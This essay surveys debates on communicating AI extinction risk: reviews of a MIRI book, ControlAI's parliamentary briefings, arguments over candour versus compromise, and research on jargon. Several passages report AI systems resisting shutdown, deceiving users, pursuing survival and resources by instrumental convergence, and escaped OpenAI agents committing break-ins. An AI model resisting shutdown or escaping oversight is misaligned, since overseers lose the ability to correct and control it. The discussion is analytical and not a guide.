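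The reviewer found the book pleasant to read but thought the authors had sacrificed precision, mainly by reasoning through analogies. "The trouble with analogies," the reviewer wrote, "is that they don't tell me where to stop." In one analogy, evolution gave humans a taste for sweet, energy-rich food, and humans then invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides no energy. The authors use this to show how trained preferences can drift from their original purpose. The reviewer drew almost the opposite lesson, reasoning that evolution favours reproduction and too much sugar makes people ill, so sucralose brings them back towards what evolution favours.

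The reviewer still had three objections. The first was that an AI with unpredictable desires might have no reason to want to survive. The second was that its desires might not be boundless. The reviewer could poison every mosquito in the garden, for example, but doesn't because that would also kill the fireflies. The third was that the authors divided the future into a time before AI could kill everyone and a time after, with no period between in which AI might attack and lose.

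A commenter gave a short answer to the objection about survival, which is that an AI can't achieve any goal if someone has shut it down. A summary of the book that Harms quotes includes the same point, yet the reviewer couldn't find an argument about it. Another reader, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies review part 2*, also considered the AI's wish to stay switched on an unstated assumption and "a major flaw". But after finishing the book, that reader came to share the authors' concern because companies are deliberately building AI that acts with a purpose. Two readers are too few to generalize from, but this argument was worth spelling out.

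The book made extinction seem possible to the outsider who reviewed it, but did not win the reviewer's support for MIRI's proposed treaty. Asked in the comments about the chance that literally everyone will die, the reviewer declined to give a number and called the burden of proof set by the title "unreasonably high". The reviewer did accept at least a 10 per cent chance that more than half of all people would die or suffer severely, and would press a "magic, zero-side effect pause button" at once. But the reviewer likened the treaty to asking a homeowners' association to condemn a war between drug cartels, and noted that the book never mentions the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal to put atomic energy under United Nations control.

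### Whether only the truth matters

Hashim, by contrast, called the book "a chore to read", with tortuous sentences and a smug tone. He thought the five pages on nuclear reactors and the Chernobyl accident should have gone to explaining technical terms and defending the book's policies. He particularly disliked the talk of bombing data centres, which he thought could have been put less shockingly, since force implicitly backs every international agreement. Shlegeris enjoyed the writing throughout but would skip the last part, while Piper thought the opening chapters unusually badly written and the second half stronger.

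Piper wanted to set aside complaints about presentation, such as the parables. If the book says that companies are about to kill everyone, she wrote, the only question that matters is whether it is right. But her own review shows why it is hard to separate that question from how the book presents its case. She found that it argues at length for three premises: a superintelligence could destroy humanity, it would almost certainly want something that does so as a side effect, and no existing plan would prevent this. She found that it barely argues for two others: that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions well without also giving it long-term goals, and that it makes no sense to wait for more warning signs.

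Piper agreed with about half of what the authors said, and she finished the book as unsure as before whether people could shape what an AI wants. She called it exasperating to "have to reconstruct half its argument". Even a reader who only wants to know whether a claim is true needs to see the reasons for it.

| Reviewer | The argument | The presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris | Sympathetic to the limited claim, rejects the unlimited one | Likes the writing, would skip the last part |
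| Collier | Rejects it | Accessible but incoherent |
| Transformer | Shares the concern, finds some assumptions unjustified | Hard to read |
| The Argument | Accepts about half | Too many missing steps |
| Semi-outsider | Worried but unconvinced | Pleasant but imprecise |
| Kraus | Unproven | Persuasive prose |

The clearest contrast is between Hashim and Kraus. Hashim agrees that companies must at some point stop until they can make advanced AI safe, but he wishes someone had made the case more carefully, so better editing might have satisfied him. Kraus didn't object to the prose and made good use of the supplement. Better wording wouldn't change his mind, because he thinks nobody yet knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, or what will happen before superintelligence.

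Soares has suggested that people who reject one part of the book should argue with those who reject a different part. A commenter then compared the objections of Shlegeris, Piper and the philosopher William MacAskill, and found no specific point on which all three agreed. Shlegeris replied that they hold similar views and had stressed different disagreements. Because the objections varied, adding one chapter couldn't have satisfied all the critics. That variety doesn't show that the book's argument is sound, since the argument fails if any necessary step fails.

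Some of Kraus's doubts can now be partly checked against events. He found it implausible that Sable could be clever enough to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem, while its makers did no real safety testing and governments had no meaningful rules. Mathematicians proved the hypothesis with the help of AI in November 2026. By then the heads of the largest AI companies had called for a slowdown, so Kraus was right that people would not get that far without reacting to the danger. But the accord those companies had signed with President Trump was voluntary. Yudkowsky and colleagues also point to break-ins by escaped OpenAI agents that summer, and complain that OpenAI was slow to admit them.

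## Telling legislators about extinction risk directly

MIRI's book takes several hours to read, and few legislators have that much time. Since late 2024, ControlAI has brought them much the same warning in brief, in-person meetings. Its staff then ask each lawmaker to support a short public statement, which lets outsiders count the supporters.

### A meeting and three paragraphs to sign

ControlAI had no contacts in the British Parliament when it began, so its staff sent cold emails to politicians of every party. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes 140 introductory briefings she gave between September 2024 and February 2026. She met parliamentarians in 126 of them and only their staff in the other 14. About 42 per cent of the sample came from the House of Commons, 35 per cent from the House of Lords, and 22 per cent from the Scottish,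 Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

Many legislators were surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer programmed it to. ControlAI's staff explain that leading experts don't know how to prevent this behavior, and describe what it could mean in more capable systems. One parliamentarian interrupted to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez now brings up practical steps earlier. She gives every party the same message, and she advises other advocates to say how certain they are and to admit when a question is outside their expertise.

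Parliamentarians who sign the British statement repeat the experts' warning, ask for binding regulation, and declare that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". When ControlAI showed the text to some MPs and staffers, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez sometimes believed them, but by 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed.

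The prediction was wrong, though the statement's wording may have made it easier for politicians to sign. The word "extinction" appears only in a report of what experts have said, so a politician can sign without personally predicting it. ControlAI's text for the public, *Sign our open statement*, is blunter. Its signatories say that "we must take decisive action right now" and call for rules to prevent the development of dangerous models.

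The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win. The number then grew steadily to 40 or 50, when supporters began introducing their colleagues. Constituents' emails probably mattered less than ControlAI's publicity suggests. lgonza estimates in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* that British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which directly produced only about 5 to 10 signatures.

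| Country | Briefed | Public supporters | What ControlAI asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | More than 150 parliamentarians | 125 (May 2026) | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI |
| Canada | More than 135 lawmakers (November 2026) | More than 40 | An international regime to prohibit superintelligence |
| United States | More than 100 members of Congress and staff | No count published | A global prohibition on superintelligence |

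Ishual did the Canadian briefings alone. He explains in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (2026) that he was a safety researcher in Yoshua Bengio's group before he joined ControlAI. He has met more than 100 of Canada's roughly 335 MPs, for at least half an hour each. In the United States, ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices by the spring of 2026, according to lgonza.

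The Canadian statement calls for a prohibition, a stronger demand than the British one makes, and its supporters equal in number about 30 per cent of the lawmakers briefed. In Britain, about 48.5 per cent of politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. Asking for a prohibition may therefore lose some signatures, but far from all of them. The comparison is loose, because the Canadian statement became public only in June 2026, and by then ControlAI could tell Canadians that more than 100 British lawmakers had already signed the British one.

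### Whether ignorance is the obstacle

Gabriel Alfour, who devised this approach, concluded from it in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that most policymakers have never heard of superintelligence, extinction risk or what preventing either would take. Most AI policy organisations, he wrote, behave as if policymakers had heard the case and resisted it.

1. To get a politician to act, an advocate has to win their attention, inform them, persuade them to care, and give them something to do.
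2. Persuasion is the easiest of these, because politicians want to stay alive like everybody else.
3. Worrying about respectability and the Overton window makes sense only if persuasion is the hard part.
4. So organisations should get meetings and mention extinction in them, and leave compromises until politicians know about the danger.

Before the campaign, policy experts had told ControlAI that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction or binding regulation, and some recommended talking about "current issues" instead. Alfour thinks the signatures prove them wrong. He also accuses the AI safety community of continually inventing respectable alternatives to telling people the truth, a pattern he calls the "spectre" in his title. His examples are technical research, testing organisations and think tanks that rarely mention extinction.

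He is right that many lawmakers had not heard the claim, and García Martínez's experience supports him. But ControlAI's own success rate counts against his second premise, because slightly more than half of the unconvinced politicians who were briefed did not sign afterwards. Information was not enough to make them sign. Some may have agreed but seen no advantage in saying so, and others may not have believed the claim. Politicians who accept a meeting with ControlAI are also likely to be more receptive than those who ignore the email.

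Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reported in 2025 that policymakers tended to dismiss concerns about existential risk as "overblown and speculative", and that they had moved away from the subject at that year's international summit in Paris. By then, Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, had told American senators in a written statement to a Senate forum that human extinction was the most likely outcome of building smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment.

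Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, shares Alfour's diagnosis but expects much less of one meeting. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), he cites research on long doorstep conversations, which have unusually good evidence behind them but shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He concludes that half an hour with a minister's busy chief of staff will achieve "almost nothing", and that officials need to hear the same message from several independent people. This implies that officials need persuading more than informing, since someone who merely lacked a fact would need to hear it only once.

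### Whether saying less is lying

Alfour had already made a moral case for candour in 2023, in an Effective Altruism Forum post with Connor Leahy, who now directs ControlAI's American work. They wrote that they kept hearing from people in AI safety that stopping progress towards AGI would be best but wasn't feasible, and that anyone who asked for it would lose influence over the measures that were. These people concluded that it was better to advocate the feasible measures and avoid saying anything false.

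Leahy and Gabe replied that hiding your beliefs in a way that predictably misleads people "is lying", whatever you intend. Their main example was responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to strengthen its safety measures as its models become more capable. They believed that many people who praised these policies privately thought a saner world would stop AGI development. Because these people praised the policies loudly but said little about stopping, Leahy and Gabe kept hearing that most of the AI safety community disagreed with them. "If you feel stuck in the Overton window," they wrote, "it is because YOU ARE the Overton window." On this account, staying silent for tactical reasons harms candid advocates by making them look extreme.

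One commenter applied the argument to the testimony of OpenAI's Sam Altman before the US Senate in May 2023. Altman had once written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When a senator asked him about that remark, he talked about jobs. Pressed to name his worst fear, he said the industry might "cause significant harm to the world". The commenter called this a lie of omission. The testimony is a better example than the scaling policies because a legislator had asked directly and Altman left out what he had written before.

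Most advocates face an easier case. Another commenter imagined someone who wants a $20 minimum wage but campaigns for $15 because it can pass. That isn't dishonest unless the campaigner hides the preference for $20 elsewhere. In the same way, someone can tell a minister that only an international halt would remove the danger, then recommend mandatory testing because the minister can deliver it. A third commenter asked whether the people Leahy and Gabe accused of hiding a belief actually held it, and worried that the standard Leahy and Gabe applied would lead people to suspect dishonesty in ordinary disagreements.

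The minimum-wage example answers the charge of lying only for advocates who state both halves of their position. An advocate who recommends testing and never mentions the halt leaves the minister thinking that testing would be enough. Segerie describes a case of this kind, in which about ten organisations, most of which had signed a call for "red lines" on AI, drafted a joint submission to an international consultation without naming any specific risk. They feared that officials would reject the whole submission if it named a risk the officials didn't believe in. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission.

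ControlAI's British statement does not fully meet the standard that Leahy and Gabe set. ControlAI wants a prohibition on superintelligence, but the statement is a call for regulation. García Martínez says the statement was meant to raise awareness and build a coalition, and that she turned to the case for a prohibition as parliamentarians came to understand the problem. This softens the demand but not the description of the danger, and ControlAI states the stronger demand on its home page, where any MP can find it. That is honest by the test of the minimum-wage example, but it is also close to what Leahy and Gabe condemned in 2023, when they objected to people who made their milder position the more visible one.

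A commenter on LessWrong also criticised the campaign against deepfakes that ControlAI ran before it concentrated on superintelligence. The commenter called the campaign misleading and guessed that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour rejected the charge and pointed to a longer report that set out the arguments. They didn't settle the dispute, but it shows that even advocates who insist on candour can have their motives doubted when they lead with a lesser harm.

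### Sounding as if you mean it

Nate Soares of MIRI argued in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that advocates should be candid because listeners take social cues from the speaker. A listener is more likely to take extinction seriously if the speaker presents it as an obvious and serious problem than if the speaker seems ashamed of the idea. Advocates don't need to present the concern as a fringe view, since they can point out that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies share it.

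He described a dinner with an elected official at which he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that they had much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

The story shows that caution can be wasted on someone who already agrees. A single dinner can't show that boldness persuades someone who disagrees, which is harder. MIRI's other reasons for bluntness, such as its belief that audiences notice manipulation, also rest mostly on experience. García Martínez cautions that parliamentarians spend all day meeting people who want to influence them, so to them a confident manner is "cheap and often suspect". An advocate can follow both her advice and Soares's by speaking about the danger without embarrassment and being open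 about what nobody knows.

Those qualifications are easy to lose when other people repeat the message. *AI Safety Briefing*, a volunteer's handout for members of Congress, says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "estimates a 10-25% chance of civilizational catastrophe". One of the commenters on Leahy and Gabe's post had noted in 2023 that Amodei only implied such a figure on a podcast, without giving a timeframe or saying whether it depended on what Anthropic did.

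### The cost of asking for too much

The usual objection to this approach is that officials stop listening to people who ask for more than officials can deliver. A legislator has limited time and will spend it on advocates who propose an amendment rather than those who demand a halt to an industry. An animal advocate commenting on Leahy and Gabe's post doubted that any social movement would have made progress without compromising and meeting people where they were.

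This objection is to what advocates demand, and it gives them no reason to play down the danger. García Martínez accepts part of it. She advises campaigners to decide which parts of a policy are essential and not to lose the whole policy over a minor detail. For example, someone who would accept either a carbon tax or tradable permits has room to bargain. ControlAI treats preventing superintelligence as essential, so it refuses to support moratoriums on data centres, which it says do not deal with extinction risk, even though they might slow AI.

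There is some evidence from Canada that lawmakers will still meet with an advocate after he makes an ambitious request. Ishual has given more than 200 briefings, well above the number of lawmakers he has met, so some of them probably agreed to see him again, though others may have sent staff. But agreeing to a second meeting commits a politician to much less than a vote does.

Political feasibility has also changed quickly. By September 2026, dozens of American lawmakers from both parties were promoting proposals to regulate AI models, according to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (Hindustan Times, 2026). The proposed Sanders–Casar ban followed within two weeks, though *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) described its backers as one wing of one party. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identified three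 serious bills on frontier AI, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. People who had advised against mentioning binding rules were too cautious, but those who thought a ban was out of reach have not yet been proved wrong, since none of the three bills centers on one.

### A scale of understanding

Segerie tried to measure how far politicians have come. He describes four levels through which a policymaker has to pass.

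| Level | What the policymaker thinks or does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Knows that serious people see a big problem |
| 1 | Is convinced that AI poses an existential risk |
| 2 | Actively pushes for safety |
| 3 | Pushes for safety even at some cost, or alone |

He estimated that 40 members of the US Congress, about 7 per cent, had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026. In a comment, he gave the count as 39, with 21 Democrats and 18 Republicans. He placed these public discussions at level 0 or 1 and thought about three members had reached level 3. At least a third of the policymakers he had met in international forums had not reached even level 0.

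Segerie warns readers that he has "skin in this game" because his think tank does the kind of work he wants funders to support, and he tells them to discount his argument accordingly. He also reports that the count in Congress grew from a handful in early 2023 and doubles roughly every 5.5 months. But growth from a handful to 40 in about three and a half years is only three or four doublings, or roughly one a year, so the 5.5-month rate can describe only part of that period.

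Another of Segerie's counts was disputed because the result depends heavily on the method. He searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found the word "takeover" in only one. A reader then used an AI model to check each submission for the idea instead of the word, and found 108 that raised loss of control or something like it. Segerie replied that only about nine of those he rechecked discussed extinction or human disempowerment in truly existential terms. Both may be right, because people could lose control of an AI system without everyone dying. The count for Congress combines AGI with loss of control, so it is an even weaker guide to how many members worry about extinction.

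Public remarks can also be hard to place on the scale. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi telling a House hearing that AI, whether American or Chinese, "should not be released until we know it's safe". Someone at level 1 might say that, but so might someone worried about faulty products. Another reader proposed an eight-level scale that separates privately agreeing that the risk is serious from saying so on the record, and Segerie accepted the change.

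### What a signature shows

A British signatory could be at almost any level on these scales. The opening sentence of ControlAI's statement reports what experts have said, so even someone at level 0 could agree with it. The sentence about national and global security goes further, but a politician could accept it while thinking mainly of cyberattacks or foreign powers.

Some signatories may not have had a briefing first. If 48.5 per cent of roughly 160 meetings led to a signature, those meetings account for about 78 of the 125 signatories, which leaves more than 40 who signed by email or before their meeting began. This estimate is rough because several politicians can attend one meeting and some meetings were follow-ups, but ControlAI's total is clearly not a count of people convinced by a briefing.

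A sceptic commenting on *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community* looked for other signs that the MPs who signed were convinced. He counted about 35 members of the House of Commons, out of 650, among the 112 signatories at the time. He then picked five of them at random and searched online for what they had said about AI. One had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence. For the others he found either nothing or remarks about deepfakes, sexualised images and the climate effects of data centres. The number of signatures did not impress him either, because 33 MPs had signed a different motion about AI that month. Alfour answered that he was claiming only that the experts had been wrong about what politicians could be told, and the signatures do support that narrower claim.

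Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who helps lead the campaign, plainly understands the argument. She told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that companies were racing towards superintelligence despite admitting that it could threaten humanity's existence. But when she described success, she asked for "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI capabilities, official recognition of the threat, and guardrails. Those aims are compatible with banning superintelligence, but a listener would not have guessed from them that ControlAI wanted a ban.

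Actions that take more effort than adding a name are better evidence of a politician's support. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, an MP who supports the campaign, drafted, with ControlAI's help, an amendment that would let ministers order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it. The House of Lords had also held two debates in January, one on an international moratorium. A politician who was only being polite would not bother to do these things, but the parliamentarians who did them are far fewer than the 125 who added their names.

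lgonza compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and found it among the fastest, at about 94 parliamentarians a year with roughly three staff working on Parliament. The comparison comes from allies. lgonza and a co-author belong to a volunteer group that some of ControlAI's staff founded, which they disclose, and they chose the campaigns and judged how demanding each request was. Friends of the Earth's climate campaign of 2005 is their most instructive example. It collected 412 MPs' signatures on a parliamentary motion, which lgonza considers a low-commitment act, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. Cheap signatures can therefore come before a real law, but that campaign also had more than 100 allied organisations and some 200,000 people writing to their MPs.

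## Required reading, jargon and the complaint of gatekeeping

ControlAI's staff explain extinction risk to legislators in one meeting and don't ask them to read anything first. Critics say that the communities where people first discussed the problem often gatekeep instead, making reading, vocabulary or credentials a condition for newcomers to be heard, intentionally or not.

Jacob Haimes, who hosts the podcast *Into AI Safety*, made this complaint about LessWrong and effective altruism in June 2025. He argued that people who consider certain texts essential to contributing will find it easy to dismiss anyone who hasn't read them. The texts are also "prohibitively long", he said, and often introduce unintuitive new terms for ideas that already exist. He said this fills conversations with "conceptual landmines", and the other person may stop listening to a newcomer who sets one off. Haimes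 thinks this leads almost everyone who wants to work on AI safety to believe that they must change first. He also thinks a field whose members have all read the same things will solve problems badly.

He named no examples of such terms and was giving his own impressions. But his guest on that episode, Will Petillo, who welcomes new volunteers at PauseAI, described a similar attitude. Petillo said people in the field had made little effort to reach the public because they thought the topic was too complicated, or that people who only believed they understood it would push the cause off course. He had worried about this himself. He had first read Yudkowsky 10 or 15 years earlier, and when he heard about a protest, he joined PauseAI's online chat, which took one click, partly to argue with the organisers and make sure they knew what they were doing. He found they had thought about it more than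 he had assumed.

Holly Elmore made a harsher charge the same month in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, a series of short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. She wrote that effective altruists saw themselves as a "technocracy elite, not as humble grassroots organizers". She also accused many of them of being squeamish about describing the danger in terms people can understand, and afraid of losing face with insiders. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, agreed that courage was a problem and said he had struggled with it himself. Another commenter, Esben Kran, reported that the policy professionals he met were "infinitely scared" to mention extinction or a pause.

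Both men confirmed that people were afraid, but neither said they looked down on the public. A third commenter, who posts as Denkenberger, guessed that most effective altruists would oppose a pause because they think it would increase the risk. If so, Elmore was partly describing a disagreement about policy. She once had some sympathy with the insiders' caution. In 2022, before she became a campaigner, she worried about the biased thinking that politics rewards and asked whether people in political campaigns should stay out of some of the community's discussions.

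### Telling campaigners that they don't understand AI

Critics treat campaigners without technical credentials similarly, saying they don't understand the systems they want to pause. Elmore, who trained as an evolutionary biologist, summed up the response she gets from effective altruists as "You're not being nice and/or smart enough". Politicians face similar criticism. Nancy Pelosi opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, calling the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".

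Critics have sometimes found a real mistake. In February 2024 Elmore led a protest at OpenAI after the company changed its usage policy, which had restricted military uses, and took on work with the Pentagon. She wrongly wrote in her press release that OpenAI had changed its charter, the document that sets out its guiding principles. She was horrified when she noticed the error, because breaking a charter is much more serious than revising a usage policy, and she spent hours correcting every copy she could find.

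Mikhail Samin, who had attended the protest, thought that even the corrected message misled people. He wrote that OpenAI was only helping a Pentagon research agency with open-source cybersecurity tools and discussing how to prevent suicide among veterans, and that it still banned using its services to develop weapons. Elmore called this criticism "abstruse". But the difference between working with the Pentagon and working on weapons is easy to explain, and it would matter to a protester who objects to weapons, though not to one who objects to all military work.

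The broader charge that only people who understand AI systems can judge whether to pause them is much weaker. Credentials don't settle the question, because Hinton and Bengio have called for a prohibition on superintelligence while LeCun, who shared computing's highest award with them, dismisses the danger. The engineers don't fully understand what they are building either. Petillo recalled a story about OpenAI employees placing bets on what a new model would be able to do once trained. Campaigners want a pause partly because of this unpredictability.

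Technical knowledge matters more when campaigners say exactly what to pause. Petillo told Haimes that PauseAI had begun with a specific limit on computing power, but that this limit could go out of date if progress came from better algorithms or from further training of existing models. He defended "necessary vagueness" for that reason. If an expert objects that a particular threshold would miss dangerous systems, campaigners have to answer that objection and can't just point to their right to be heard.

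### When a distinction is worth learning

Some distinctions change the conclusion, and a critic who doesn't know them will attack a claim that nobody makes. When Denkenberger cited the researcher Carl Shulman as an opponent of a pause, for example, Elmore replied that Shulman had told her he meant unilateral pauses, which PauseAI does not advocate. In the longer quotation that Denkenberger then gave, Shulman said that he might think differently about a binding agreement backed by all the great powers, but also that a pause would do more good later than now. So Shulman was criticising a policy that PauseAI doesn't propose, as Elmore said, but he also objected to the timing of the one it does.

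Anyone who ignored those two distinctions would have misreported Shulman, and Besiroglu's demand for more nuance is reasonable in cases like this. But "alone or together" and "now or later" are not jargon, and nobody needs a reading list to follow them. Two questions can help to separate a distinction that people need from one that only keeps them out:

1. Does the conclusion change if the speaker leaves it out?
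2. Can the speaker put it in ordinary words?

If leaving out a distinction doesn't change the conclusion, the speaker can leave it out. If it does change the conclusion and ordinary words can express the distinction, the speaker should use them instead of the technical term, at least in public. The speaker has a good reason to ask people to study first only when ordinary words can't express it.

One example is "alignment", which roughly means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to pursue. Most people already know that AI can do harm if it malfunctions or someone misuses it. Someone who considers only these risks will want better testing and rules for users. The case for a pause depends largely on a third possibility, that an AI could work very well, belong to a company with good intentions, and still pursue something its makers never wanted. Leaving this out changes the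 conclusion, so the idea passes the first question. It also passes the second, as this sentence shows: "Nobody knows how to make sure that an AI wants what we want it to want."

The word "aligned" is less helpful. Some people call a system aligned if it does what its owner wants, and others only if it does what is good for humanity. An AI that helped its owner seize power would be aligned only in the first sense. A speaker limited to ordinary words has to say which they mean, so plain language is more exact here than the technical term.

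"Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would still pursue some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Readers who don't know this idea can mistake Yudkowsky and Soares's argument for a claim that machines will develop a survival instinct like an animal's. One sentence is enough to correct the mistake. A commenter explained to the outsider who reviewed MIRI's book that an AI can't achieve any goal if someone has shut it down.

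That sentence leaves out that an AI with a goal it can finish has less reason to gather resources endlessly than one with a goal it can always pursue further. This distinction affects how worried someone should be, and it too can be explained in ordinary words. Before he turned to advocacy, Petillo helped with a project to build software that would turn any open-ended goal into a limited one.

Both ideas are therefore worth explaining to the public, and neither needs its technical name. The physicist and novelist Alan Lightman says something similar about science in general in Physics Today's *Speak plainly to attract people to STEM, study suggests*. He says there is almost always a nontechnical way to make a technical point, and that jargon can serve as shorthand once someone has defined it. Haimes's complaint is fair if people use the shorthand with newcomers who haven't had it explained.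 It is less fair to long texts such as the online supplement to MIRI's book, because some arguments are long in any vocabulary. Collier and Harms, for example, disagreed about whether lessons from weak AI would carry over to superintelligence, and plainer words would not have made that dispute much shorter.

### What jargon does to readers

Hillary Shulman, who studies communication at Ohio State University, and her colleagues tested whether jargon makes people feel excluded. They had 650 American adults read short paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue, written either with jargon or in plain language. Grabmeier (2020), in *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics*, gives examples. Some participants read that a surgical robot works "because of AI integration through motion scaling and tremor reduction". Others read that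 its programming "makes the robot's movements more precise and less shaky". Half of those who got the jargon could see a definition by holding the mouse over a term.

People who read the jargon said they were less interested in science and less qualified to discuss it. *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (2020) attributes this to readers identifying less with the scientific community. Shulman told Grabmeier that difficult words signal to people "that they don't belong", and that defining the words doesn't help.

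*Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues, 2019) uses data from the same 650 people. On a seven-point scale of how easy the text was to read, the average rating was 4.57 with jargon and 5.27 without it. Jargon accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in these ratings, and the definitions made no detectable difference to them. Readers who found the text harder were also more inclined to argue against it and saw the technologies as riskier. But Bullock and colleagues estimated that, by making the text harder to read, jargon lowered support for the technologies by only 0.08 points on a seven-point scale.

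The finding about definitions is also narrower than Shulman's summary suggests. Each paragraph had ten jargon terms in three sentences, far more than most campaigners would use, and readers had to look for the definitions. The experiment therefore doesn't show that explaining one term in the same sentence is useless. The researchers did not measure comprehension directly and warn that their online sample did not represent the population.

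Jargon may do less damage when people think a subject is urgent. *Don't dumb it down* (Shulman and Bullock, 2020), an experiment with 393 people early in the pandemic, found that jargon made messages about flood risk and emergency policy harder to read and less persuasive, but had no such effect on messages about COVID-19. Campaigners can't count on the public to tolerate jargon about existential risk as well, since it has ranked low among people's concerns about AI.

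A later experiment fits Haimes's description of newcomers more closely. *Jargon in the Workplace Reduces Processing Fluency* (2025) found that jargon made employees less confident in their abilities and less inclined to seek or share information. If newcomers to AI safety react the same way, the people who most need an explanation will be the least likely to ask for one, and insiders may never notice that they have put anyone off.

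### What easy texts do to readers

Lisa Scharrer and her colleagues in Germany studied the opposite danger in *The seduction of easiness* (2012). In two experiments, they gave people without expertise scientific arguments that were either easy or difficult to understand. The easy arguments persuaded participants more, and made them more confident in their own evaluation and less inclined to ask an expert for help.

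The researchers later repeated this with real articles on medical findings. *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017) describes how 73 Germans read some articles from the popular press, including the tabloid *Bild*, and some written for specialists. They agreed more with the claims in the press articles and felt less need to consult an expert after reading them.

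A later experiment by Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021), *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, tested 43 students who firmly believed that humans cause climate change. When a text supported that belief, students who read an easy version agreed with it more (5.63 out of 7, against 4.79 for a difficult version) and found its author more credible. When a text attributed climate change to natural causes, the easy version had no advantage.

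These samples are small, and other researchers have had mixed results. Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, showed 179 students animated summaries of psychology studies. Students rated plain summaries as more credible than technical ones (5.16 against 4.56 out of 7). The plain summaries also made them more confident that they could evaluate the study, but not significantly more ready to decide without further information. A four-and-a-half-minute video warning students about the bias had no effect.

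Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025), in *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, ran the largest test of the whole pattern. They varied the amount of jargon in a text read by 1,192 people and found none of the harmful effects of plain language. Readers of the plainer text thought better of the author's integrity and good will. Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues (2023), in *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries*, found in a preregistered study of 1,467 people that readers trusted easier summaries no more than difficult ones, but that a more scientific style increased trust.

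| Experiment | Readers | Confidence in own judgement after easy text | Wish for expert help or more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press and specialist articles, described by Fradera | 73 | Higher | Lower |
| Scharrer and colleagues, claims that readers already believed | 43 | Higher (4.56 against 3.51) | Lower (3.88 against 4.86) |
| Scharrer and colleagues, claims that contradicted their beliefs | 43 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
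| Salzmann and colleagues | 179 | Slightly higher (3.52 against 3.11) | No clear difference |
| Fick and colleagues | 1,192 | No harmful effect | No harmful effect |

Scharrer's team describe the effects in their earlier work as medium to large. An effect that size should have shown up among 1,192 people if it were general, so it probably depends on the topic or on how hard the technical version is to read. The evidence that simple texts make people overconfident is too inconsistent to justify keeping jargon in a message to the public.

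### Why the findings pull in opposite directions

Shulman and Scharrer observed much the same reaction in readers. People who find a text easy feel that they know the subject and can judge it, while people who find it hard feel out of their depth. The two researchers' results seem to support opposite advice, Shulman's for plain language and Scharrer's against it, because they view that confidence differently. Shulman treats it as a benefit because she wants readers to feel qualified to take part, whereas Scharrer treats it as a mistake because she wants them to recognise when they need an expert.

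Which of them is right depends on what people are judging. Someone who has read one clear article about a safety technique still can't tell whether it would control a superintelligence, and should be wary of feeling that they can. But how much risk of extinction to accept in return for AI's benefits is not a technical question, and people who feel unqualified to discuss it will leave it to the companies. The demand for a pause involves both judgements. Advice to consult an expert is also less useful here than for a question about blood pressure, because the experts disagree.

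Scharrer and colleagues report that easy texts are more persuasive even when the source is obviously not credible, so plain language may help the claim that "AI is only a tool" as much as the claim that "AI could kill everyone". Their experiment on climate change also suggests that a simple text can make supporters more confident without winning over opponents. However, they deliberately chose students with strong beliefs, and many people have no settled view about superintelligence, so the result may not apply to them.

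Jargon can also mislead people who are comfortable with it. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 participants in total. Adding jargon to circular explanations, which only restate what they are supposed to explain, made readers 0.68 points more satisfied because they assumed the unfamiliar words filled the gap. This happened even when the researchers had invented the words. When an explanation was already complete, replacing ordinary words with jargon made it less satisfying and harder to understand.

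This helps reconcile the findings, since Shulman's team had replaced plain words in paragraphs that already made sense. It also suggests a risk for advocates. "An AI would seek power because of instrumental convergence" sounds like an explanation, but to anyone who doesn't know the term it means little more than that AIs would seek power because they tend to. A listener may accept it and still be unable to tell someone else why an AI would seek power.

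Cruz and Lombrozo also found that asking people to write their own explanation exposed the gap. Satisfaction with the circular, jargon-filled versions then fell by 0.42 points, while satisfaction with the plain ones rose slightly. Advocates can try writing their own explanation before they tell a newcomer to do the reading.

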